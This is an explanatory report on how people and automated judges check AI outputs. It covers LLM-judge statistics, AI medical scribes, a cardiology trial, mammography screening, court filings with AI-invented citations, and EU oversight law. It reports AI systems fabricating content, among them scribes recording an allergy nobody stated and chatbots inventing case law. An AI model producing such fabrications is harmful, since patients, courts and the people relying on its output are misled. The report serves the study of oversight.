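On a set of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people in 77.8% of cases when it had to judge them all. With a target of 80% agreement, the system settled 79.1% of cases, and with a target of 85% it settled 63.2%. It met the higher target in 91% of 1,000 trials, but when the researchers used GPT-4 alone and left out the margin for sampling error, it met the target in only 54%. The method works with any judge, and newer models would probably settle more cases.

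The cases left for people are likely to be harder for them too. When several people labelled the same cases, an average of 90.2% chose the majority answer in the cases the system settled, compared with 81.5% in the cases it did not. An organisation using this method may therefore need two reviewers for many of the remaining cases.

The guarantee covers agreement with people, which is a poor measure of safety when errors are rare. In the invented queue, a program that passed every output would be right 98% of the time and would catch no errors. A better guarantee would limit the share of passed outputs that contain an error. By the rule of three, showing that this share is below 0.5% takes about 600 passed outputs in which careful reviewers find no errors.

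An automated judge can also give wrong verdicts with high confidence on a whole class of errors. The labelled cases show how often its accepted verdicts are wrong on average, but not which verdicts are wrong. If the people who labelled those cases missed the same errors, the judge's mistakes count as correct verdicts.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human labels

An organisation that only wants to know its error rate can use a judge whose individual verdicts are unreliable, as long as people also label a small random sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that sample to correct the judge's count:

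estimated error rate = judge's rate over all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge flags 4% of 10,000 outputs. People label 500 of them at random and find errors in 30 (6%), while the judge flags 18 of the same 500 (3.6%). The judge's rate in the sample is 2.4 percentage points too low, so adding 2.4 points to its overall rate of 4% gives an estimated error rate of 6.4% for all the outputs.

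This is higher than the 6% that people found because the judge flagged a smaller share of the sample than of all the outputs, so the sample probably had a slightly lower error rate than the outputs as a whole.

The judge also makes the estimate more precise. If 15 of its 18 flags are among the 30 errors that people found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.7% to 8.1%. With human labels alone, it runs from 3.9% to 8.1%, and people would have to label about 750 outputs to get the same precision without the judge.

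*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for any sample size. Unlike the screening correction that Lee and colleagues use, the method does not require separate estimates of the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. It also does not divide by a number that could be close to zero. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the human labels, the result can still be less precise than using the human labels alone, so later versions of the method give such a judge less weight.

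The labelled sample must include outputs that the judge passed, or it will contain none of the judge's misses. Most versions of the method also require people to choose the sample without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that let people choose which items to label as results come in.

The method corrects the judge's mistakes but not the reviewers'. The 6.4% is an estimate of the error rate reviewers would report if they read everything. If they catch only 60% of errors and raise no false alarms, the true error rate would be about 10.7%.

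### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed for this kind of estimate, no matter how many outputs it judges.

The size of the saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels:

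gain ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

A gain of 2 means that 500 human labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as 1,000 human labels alone. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are correct, and a the share that the judge grades correctly. Dorner and colleagues prove that if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the gain is at most 2.

If the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, the judge makes mistakes as often as the model does, and people have to label outputs to measure how the judge's mistakes affect its count of the model's errors. A judge that approved every output would also be right 90% of the time, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

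The judge in the invented queue meets the theorem's condition. The model is right on 98% of the 10,000 outputs, and the judge is right on 94.6%, or all but 540. The squared correlation is 0.16, which limits the gain to a factor of about 1.19. A judge that finds three-quarters of the errors would therefore make 1,000 human labels worth at most about 1,190.

Real judges also fell short of the theoretical maximum when Dorner and colleagues tested them on multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible gain stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Giving verdicts as probabilities helped a little. Gains rarely exceeded 1.5 in earlier research that Dorner and colleagues cite.

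The theorem assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that the human labels are correct, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate has to be right on average. Sampling some groups of outputs more heavily can increase the gain, though it rarely raised it above 2 in the researchers' tests of leading models.

The limit of 2 does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could have a gain of up to 4. In the prediction-powered inference example, the judge disagreed with people on 3.6% of outputs and the model erred on 6%, so the limit did not apply, but the gain was only about 1.5.

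The theorem also concerns only the estimate of an average, not how many individual errors a detector can find, so a judge that saves few labels can still be valuable for deciding which outputs people should read. The same limit applies to cheap human labels, such as those from crowd workers that an organisation checks against expert labels.

### The case for replacing reviewers

The invented queue may assume too high a recall for human reviewers. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, single readers found about a fifth of the errors, far fewer than the LLM judges did. If reviewers in the queue also had a recall of 20%, they would catch 30 errors by checking the judge's flags and 40 by reading everything. The judge alone would catch 150, at a small fraction of the cost.

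Some automated judges now come close to the consensus of several experts. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested one on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic. Two physicians classified each exchange separately and resolved their disagreements, with help from a third if necessary. The judge had access to approved clinical guidance. It flagged 322 of the 357 responses the physicians considered wrong (a recall of 90.2%) and 50 of the 928 they accepted (a false-alarm rate of 5.4%).

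The judge may have been right about some of those 50 responses. The researchers found that it flagged half of them as incomplete or not specific enough, though they attributed this to the judge's stricter standard. Because the physicians' consensus defined the correct answer, the judge could not have outperformed them in this test.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI models. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's highest-rated human reviewer, on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that none of the human reviewers had mentioned.

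Given these results, human review is probably not always the safer option. When outputs are routine and the criteria are clear, a good automated judge with the right evidence may well catch more errors than one hurried person. An organisation that insists on human review in that case could be paying for a worse result.

The evidence for replacing every reviewer is weaker. In the Mayo Clinic study, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own answers and passed 35 that were wrong. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors could be a problem and recommend keeping physicians for uncertain or safety-sensitive cases. They also cite research by Williams and colleagues in which the best judge matched clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria. Li and colleagues found that LLM judges in healthcare often agree moderately to strongly with experts, but that their reliability varies greatly between tasks.

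GPT-5.2's advantage in scientific review also has limits. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average, so the models may have left out weaker points. The models also made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human reviewers. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, against 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so a panel of AI reviewers would probably find a narrower range of problems than a human panel. Replacing one of three human reviewers with a model looks much more promising than replacing all three.

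### How well people and AI perform together

In most experiments, a person and an AI working together have not done better than the better of the two alone, even though combining them should help when each notices things the other misses. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23, with both figures adjusted for small samples.

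Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the team beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

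If that is right, having a person check a judge's flags is riskiest when the judge is better than the person. Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Research in healthcare has produced broadly similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues covering 52 studies. It found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which Sebin and Sebin cite, found that the benefits of working with language models depend on the task and remain very uncertain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies. Most report benefits,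 but the studies define success inconsistently and seldom measure patient outcomes.

A newer randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 clinicians on diagnostic cases. Clinicians with their usual resources averaged 75%, while those who used a specially designed AI system averaged 85% when it gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians using it. The AI clearly helped the clinicians, but there was no sign that they improved on its answers.

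These findings may be weak evidence about a well-planned division of labour. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person received the AI's advice and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together outperformed whichever of the two did better alone (effect size 0.22), but the difference was not statistically significant.

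*A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles* describes combining labels from a language model with manual validation to find reports of randomised cancer trials among a large number of articles. This cut the number of articles people had to label by about 80%. The result scored 0.958 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. Articles of this kind usually state how a trial assigned its patients, so classifying them is easier than deciding what a clinical note should have included.

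## Clinician review of AI outputs in medicine

When an AI scribe drafts a consultation note, usually only the clinician who saw the patient checks it. They have an advantage over most reviewers because they heard the consultation and may remember something the draft leaves out, but they are often short of time.

### From recording to signature

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes how clinicians use them to produce notes. A microphone records the consultation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. A large language model drafts the note from the transcript, sometimes with information from the patient's existing record. The clinician then edits and approves the draft, which becomes part of the record.

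Both speech recognition and the language model can introduce errors. Speech recognition often mishears or drops short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", so a patient's yes or no can be lost. In a test on orthodontic records, one program changed the instructed time for wearing a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to ten minutes. The language model can then omit something that was transcribed correctly or add something nobody said. Comparing the note with the transcript reveals the language model's errors but not speech recognition errors. Some products delete the recording automatically, which protects privacy but prevents auditors from later checking the transcript against it.

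*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), an account from a clinic that uses an AI scribe, holds the clinician fully responsible for any note they sign. According to Fox and colleagues, guidance in England requires the organisation that buys a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing its own notes.

Great Britain's medicines regulator does not treat an AI scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. That exemption loses its justification if clinicians sign notes without reading them. Australia's regulator instead classifies scribes by their output, treating one as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state.

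Signing the note is often the last good chance to correct an error. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that people and programs copy, summarise and code signed notes, and that other AI tools may read them later. A wrong allergy could spread through a patient's record this way, and the people who repeat it will not have heard the consultation.

### How many errors the drafts contain

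The August 2026 census by Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, which gives an idea of how often clinicians have a failure to catch.

An AI model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It reported 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note. When they disagreed, a third model decided. The panel upheld 618 findings, but several searches often found the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that these represent about 265 distinct errors.

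A physician who co-wrote the paper checked a small sample without knowing which findings the panel had upheld. The physician accepted 20 of the 21 upheld findings and all 9 rejected ones. The independent clinician similarly accepted every suspected error. The panel may therefore have been too strict, or both clinicians too lenient.

Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes, and 27.8% of those had at least one failure under the panel's standard. The figure was 96.5% under the lenient instruction, which was closer to what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing.

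Many of the upheld findings fell into a few groups that a clinician could check first:

| What to check | Example from the census |
|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy |
| The patient's identity | The note named a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Examination findings | The note listed a temperature that the patient had taken at home as an examination finding, and gave it as 13.7°C |
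| The diagnosis | The clinician told the patient it was probably gastroenteritis, but the note gave no diagnosis |
| Completed tests | The note recorded a heart tracing as done when nobody had booked it yet |

The aspirin error could have been dangerous, because the patient had chest pain and a doctor might have withheld aspirin during a heart attack. Some of the other errors might be rarer in hospitals where the scribe can read the patient's record. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

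The census measured drafts that no clinician had edited or signed, so 31.3% is not the share of faulty notes in patients' records. Fox and colleagues also had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so the census does not show that AI scribes make more errors than doctors. They cite an evaluation by one scribe company that reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes.

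Fox and colleagues sell AI evaluation tools, but they did not use their commercial products in the census, and they released their prompts and all 618 findings. The scribe companies' terms prevented them from releasing the notes, so outsiders cannot recheck the full texts.

The paper's proposed next step is to give clinicians these notes at a realistic pace and count what they correct. It cites research from another scribe company which suggests that clinicians could miss many errors. Clinicians without help found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of that gap may be because the automated reviewer was stricter.

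### What clinicians' editing removes

O´Kane and colleagues give an encouraging figure for human review. They report that it reduced the share of speech-recognised notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figure comes from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, who studied 217 notes that physicians had dictated in 2016. Most of the improvement came before the physicians reviewed the notes:

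| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| After speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After editing by a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The number of significant errors fell by 447, with 427 of that reduction at the transcriptionist stage. Physicians then roughly halved the number that remained. O'Kane and colleagues do not mention the transcriptionists, so a reader could easily credit the whole improvement to the physicians. A clinician who uses an AI scribe normally has no transcriptionist to correct the draft first.

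Some physicians seem to have barely read what they signed. Transcriptionists left a marked blank for the physician to fill in when they could not make out a word. Zhou and colleagues found these blanks still in 16 signed notes, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

The result may also be a poor guide to AI scribes because their errors are different. Speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, as when the scribe in the Dutch-language cardiology clinic turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". But a scribe can also invent a date or a normal examination finding, which reads like any other part of a note.

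Little direct evidence shows what clinicians remove from notes drafted by language models. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from it, five removed the false entry and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions. Many of these may not have mattered, because physicians writing the same notes by hand left out the missing item in 21 of 36 cases.

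*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger pilot, which covered routine use at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own consultations. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% and, in 5.3%, an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. These figures include only errors that the physicians noticed.

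Taylor and colleagues also had editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Leaving a note unedited was not necessarily careless, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. The researchers did not check whether the edits corrected the errors.

Many of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes change clinical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits to 200 notes. About 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, and 27% involved medication. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. The sample included only edited notes, and nobody searched the final versions for remaining errors.

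A clinician's edits can also fail to improve a note's accuracy, or can reduce it. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which analyses edits to AI-drafted hospital summaries, warns that clinicians may change only the style, add claims that the patient's records do not support, or introduce new errors.

Averages can hide clinicians who edit almost nothing. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the wording of drafts. Most made moderate changes and 28 made very large ones, but four left their drafts almost unchanged. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all their AI-generated documentation and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Planting errors in drafts would show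 whether clinicians who rarely edit are careless or get better drafts.

### Cardiologists working with an AI model

A randomised trial in cardiology gives stronger evidence that a clinician with an AI model can do better than a clinician alone. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a group of nine reviewed each patient's records. One worked alone, and the other could read AMIE's assessment and ask it questions. A specialist in inherited heart disease then compared the two responses without knowing which cardiologist had used AI.

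The specialists preferred the AI-assisted response in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted responses and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted responses and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

The cardiologists who used AMIE reported a clinically significant hallucination in 7 of 107 cases (6.5%). In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report. It withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it.

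The trial does not show how often cardiologists catch hallucinations. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the cardiologists identified most of them, but do not report how many they missed. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucination they believed. If they noticed only half, the true rate would be about 13%. Some missed hallucinations could be among the errors the specialists found in the assisted responses, but nobody traced those errors to AMIE.

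The cardiologists had information that AMIE lacked. AMIE received written test reports without their dates, while the cardiologists could also see the original scans. In one case, AMIE concluded that two measurements of heart function contradicted each other and one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests. A reviewer who had only AMIE's text could not have discovered this.

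All the trial's patients came from one American centre, and the specialists' preferences do not show whether patients would have lived longer or felt better. The researchers also did not compare the assisted cardiologists with AMIE alone, so it is unclear how much the cardiologists improved on its assessments.

### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

Health services have long paid for a second human reader in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026). In many programmes the two read independently, so each may notice a cancer the other overlooked, and further discussion may settle difficult cases.

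Having two radiologists read each mammogram is expensive because they have to read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists that is likely to get worse as countries extend screening to more age groups. Even with two readers, screening in Germany detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026).

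A Swedish trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women, randomly assigned in 2021 and 2022 to screening with or without AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the others.

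*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that using AI in screening reduced the number of readings by 44.2% compared with reading every mammogram twice. For every 100 mammograms, that means about 112 readings instead of 200, so only about 12 mammograms got a second reader.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last one:

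| | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. With AI, recall is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

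The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not lead to many more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the preset limit, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The gain in recall is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced only after the trial's follow-up ended, and others might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues do not report whether AI support prevents deaths.

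The radiologists in this trial could see the AI's marks, so their judgments were not independent of it. Wrong AI advice can mislead even experienced radiologists, but the trial's results include any such harm, and screening with AI still performed at least as well overall as screening without it.

In another Swedish study, one radiologist working with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone did not do significantly worse than the two. Both results suggest that a second human reader is not always the safest choice.

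AI and radiologists seem to miss partly different cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) tested the AI version from the main Swedish trial on earlier Norwegian mammograms. The AI gave its highest score to 45% of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer. Radiologists had passed these mammograms, although some of the cancers may not have been visible yet. The other 55% would have gone to a single reader under the Swedish method.

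### Why the mammography results may not apply to AI-written text

The radiologist looks at the same original image that the mammography AI analyses, and so can still see a tumour the AI misses. With an AI scribe, the clinician reviews text the AI has written. If that text leaves out an allergy, the clinician has to remember it or return to the recording.

The mammography AI also produces a score for one narrow question. Researchers can compare thousands of scores with later cancer diagnoses and work out when a second reader is worth the cost. A consultation note contains dozens of facts, and a hospital may never learn that one of them was wrong. Automated detectors of errors in notes are also less dependable, especially on notes from real scribes.

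In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez finds that the evidence that AI helps diagnosis is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI points out findings in images. That evidence does not prove that a hospital can safely reduce the checking of AI-written notes.

A hospital could test this with a similar trial, randomly assigning notes either to a full check by two people or to a system in which a detector selects the notes that the second person checks. Independent auditors would then have to check the signed notes against the recordings, because a missing allergy has no equivalent of the later diagnosis that reveals a missed cancer.

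## Human checks in courts, public decisions and insurance

Mistakes in a court filing are more likely to be found than mistakes in a patient's note, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look for them. People who lose a benefit or an insurance payment rarely have anyone to look for mistakes on their behalf. Laws in all three areas require a person to check or decide, but what that person does varies greatly in practice.

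### What lawyers have to verify

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) cites a 2024 appeals court ruling that lawyers must read the cases they rely on. The duty is the same whether a junior colleague or an AI model found the case.

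The European Court of Human Rights expects much the same. In November 2026 it barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over 'numerous' errors in submissions* (2026). Her AI-drafted submissions cited nonexistent cases, made-up paragraphs in real judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. The court thought even a quick search of its own database would have exposed many of these errors.

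Some courts now specify in detail what a human must check. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing in the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, will be certifying that a human has independently verified it. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) explains that the reviewer must confirm that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and that the quotations and citations are accurate. If the certification is false, the court can strike the filing or dismiss the appeal.

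The September draft of the rule covered only documents prepared with generative AI, but the final version covers every filing. The court therefore does not have to establish whether anyone used AI, which is often impossible.

Other courts require less, or require checks only when AI is involved. The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) requires the signer to represent that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has preliminarily approved a rule against fabricated citations, quotations and holdings, but the rule does not cover whether a real case supports the argument. Connecticut requires independent verification of AI-generated citations and evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana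 and Mississippi, considered a special rule but decided in 2024 that existing duties were enough.

### Why relevance needs a reader

The Fifth Circuit's notice about that decision contained a small citation error, according to the National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026). It cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns forms for some bankruptcy appeals, instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on the discipline of lawyers. Nothing suggests that AI caused the error. Anyone who read the cited rule would have seen that it was the wrong one, but a program that only checked whether the rule existed would have missed the mistake.

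The website LawDistrict classified 3,609 AI-related errors in court cases, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). A mechanical lookup can expose the most common kind, but not all of them:

| Error | Share | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 53% | Searching for the case in a legal database |
| False quotation | 20% | Searching the judgment for the quoted words |
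| Real case, misrepresented | 26% | Reading the judgment |

The share of misrepresented cases is probably an underestimate, because a court can spot an invented case much faster than a misleading description of a real one.

To check relevance, a reader must work out what the earlier court decided, whether the facts of that case were similar enough, and whether the cited passage was part of the decision or only a passing remark. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about all of this. A brief can also omit the strongest case against it, which leaves the reader no citation to look up. American professional rules require lawyers to disclose binding authority they know is directly against them if the other side has not mentioned it.

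*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a lawyer in a Delaware dispute, Leiske v. Kidd, filed a corrected brief the day after opposing lawyers pointed out invented quotations in the earlier, AI-revised version. The corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

### How many cases courts have recorded

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It also includes a few decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal data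 company Vaquill (2026).

Many of the 2,184 entries do not involve a punished lawyer. Of the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, and many of the others record a warning or an order to explain. Among the lawyers' entries that list a sum of money, the median is $3,000.

The count also doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted or how many invented citations courts have missed. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Over that period, more lawyers were using AI and judges had learned to look for invented citations.

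Judges and arbitrators appear in the database too. In April 2026 a court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. The following month, Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order. The database entry lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used invented or misrepresented cases.

### When several layers of review fail

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious New York law firm, required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI and tracked whether they did. Its manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently, and the firm had a separate citation check for filings. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors*, reports that an emergency motion of 9 April 2026 still contained invented and misquoted authorities. The firm's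 list of corrections to this and related documents had dozens of items.

The firm admitted that its lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the ordinary citation check had also missed the errors. It did not say whether the people doing that check overlooked the invented cases or never looked them up. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors.

Another failure began in a judge's own office. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public education. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed phrases to the law that were not in it, and cited statements from four people who may not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

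Wingate (2025) wrote in a letter that a law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that somebody had published the draft before it went through the several levels of review his office normally used. This accounts for the errors in the first order, but the letter does not explain why the corrected version, issued after the state had pointed out errors, still cited a case that did not exist. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the judge's later injunction and gave the case to a different judge.

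Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and the final version comes with a printed copy of each case it cites. Nobody can print a case that does not exist, so this is a good check on invented citations, but it will catch a misrepresented case only if someone reads the printout.

Repeated automated review does not necessarily catch invented citations. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark case in New York, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases cited were invented. It entered judgment against his client without deciding the merits, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

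In both the Sullivan & Cromwell and Mississippi cases, an opponent found the errors when reading the document. The opponent was independent of the author, had the sources and stood to gain from finding a mistake. Few reviewers inside an organisation meet all three conditions.

### When the GDPR requires a human decision

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing somebody a benefit or a loan would normally count as such a decision.

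An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore sometimes requires human involvement before the decision and sometimes only after a complaint.

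The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a person who approves whatever the program recommends. The EU's data protection regulators ruled this out in guidelines they revised in 2018. In their view, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

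Courts have looked at what reviewers do as well as at their job descriptions. Uber closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found this review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge.

The EU's Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the agency's automated score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to grant a loan. The score then counts as an automated decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every applicant with a low score.

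The right to overrule a program can have little effect in practice, as Poland's former system for unemployed people shows. From 2014, a program sorted each person into one of three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. The foundation attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of having to justify the change to a supervisor, which suggests that many clerks were not deciding freely. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

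### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, rate people's creditworthiness or help judges research the law.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

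- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure

Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office could not comply simply by telling an untrained clerk to approve the system's outputs.

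When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could do some of the most harm.

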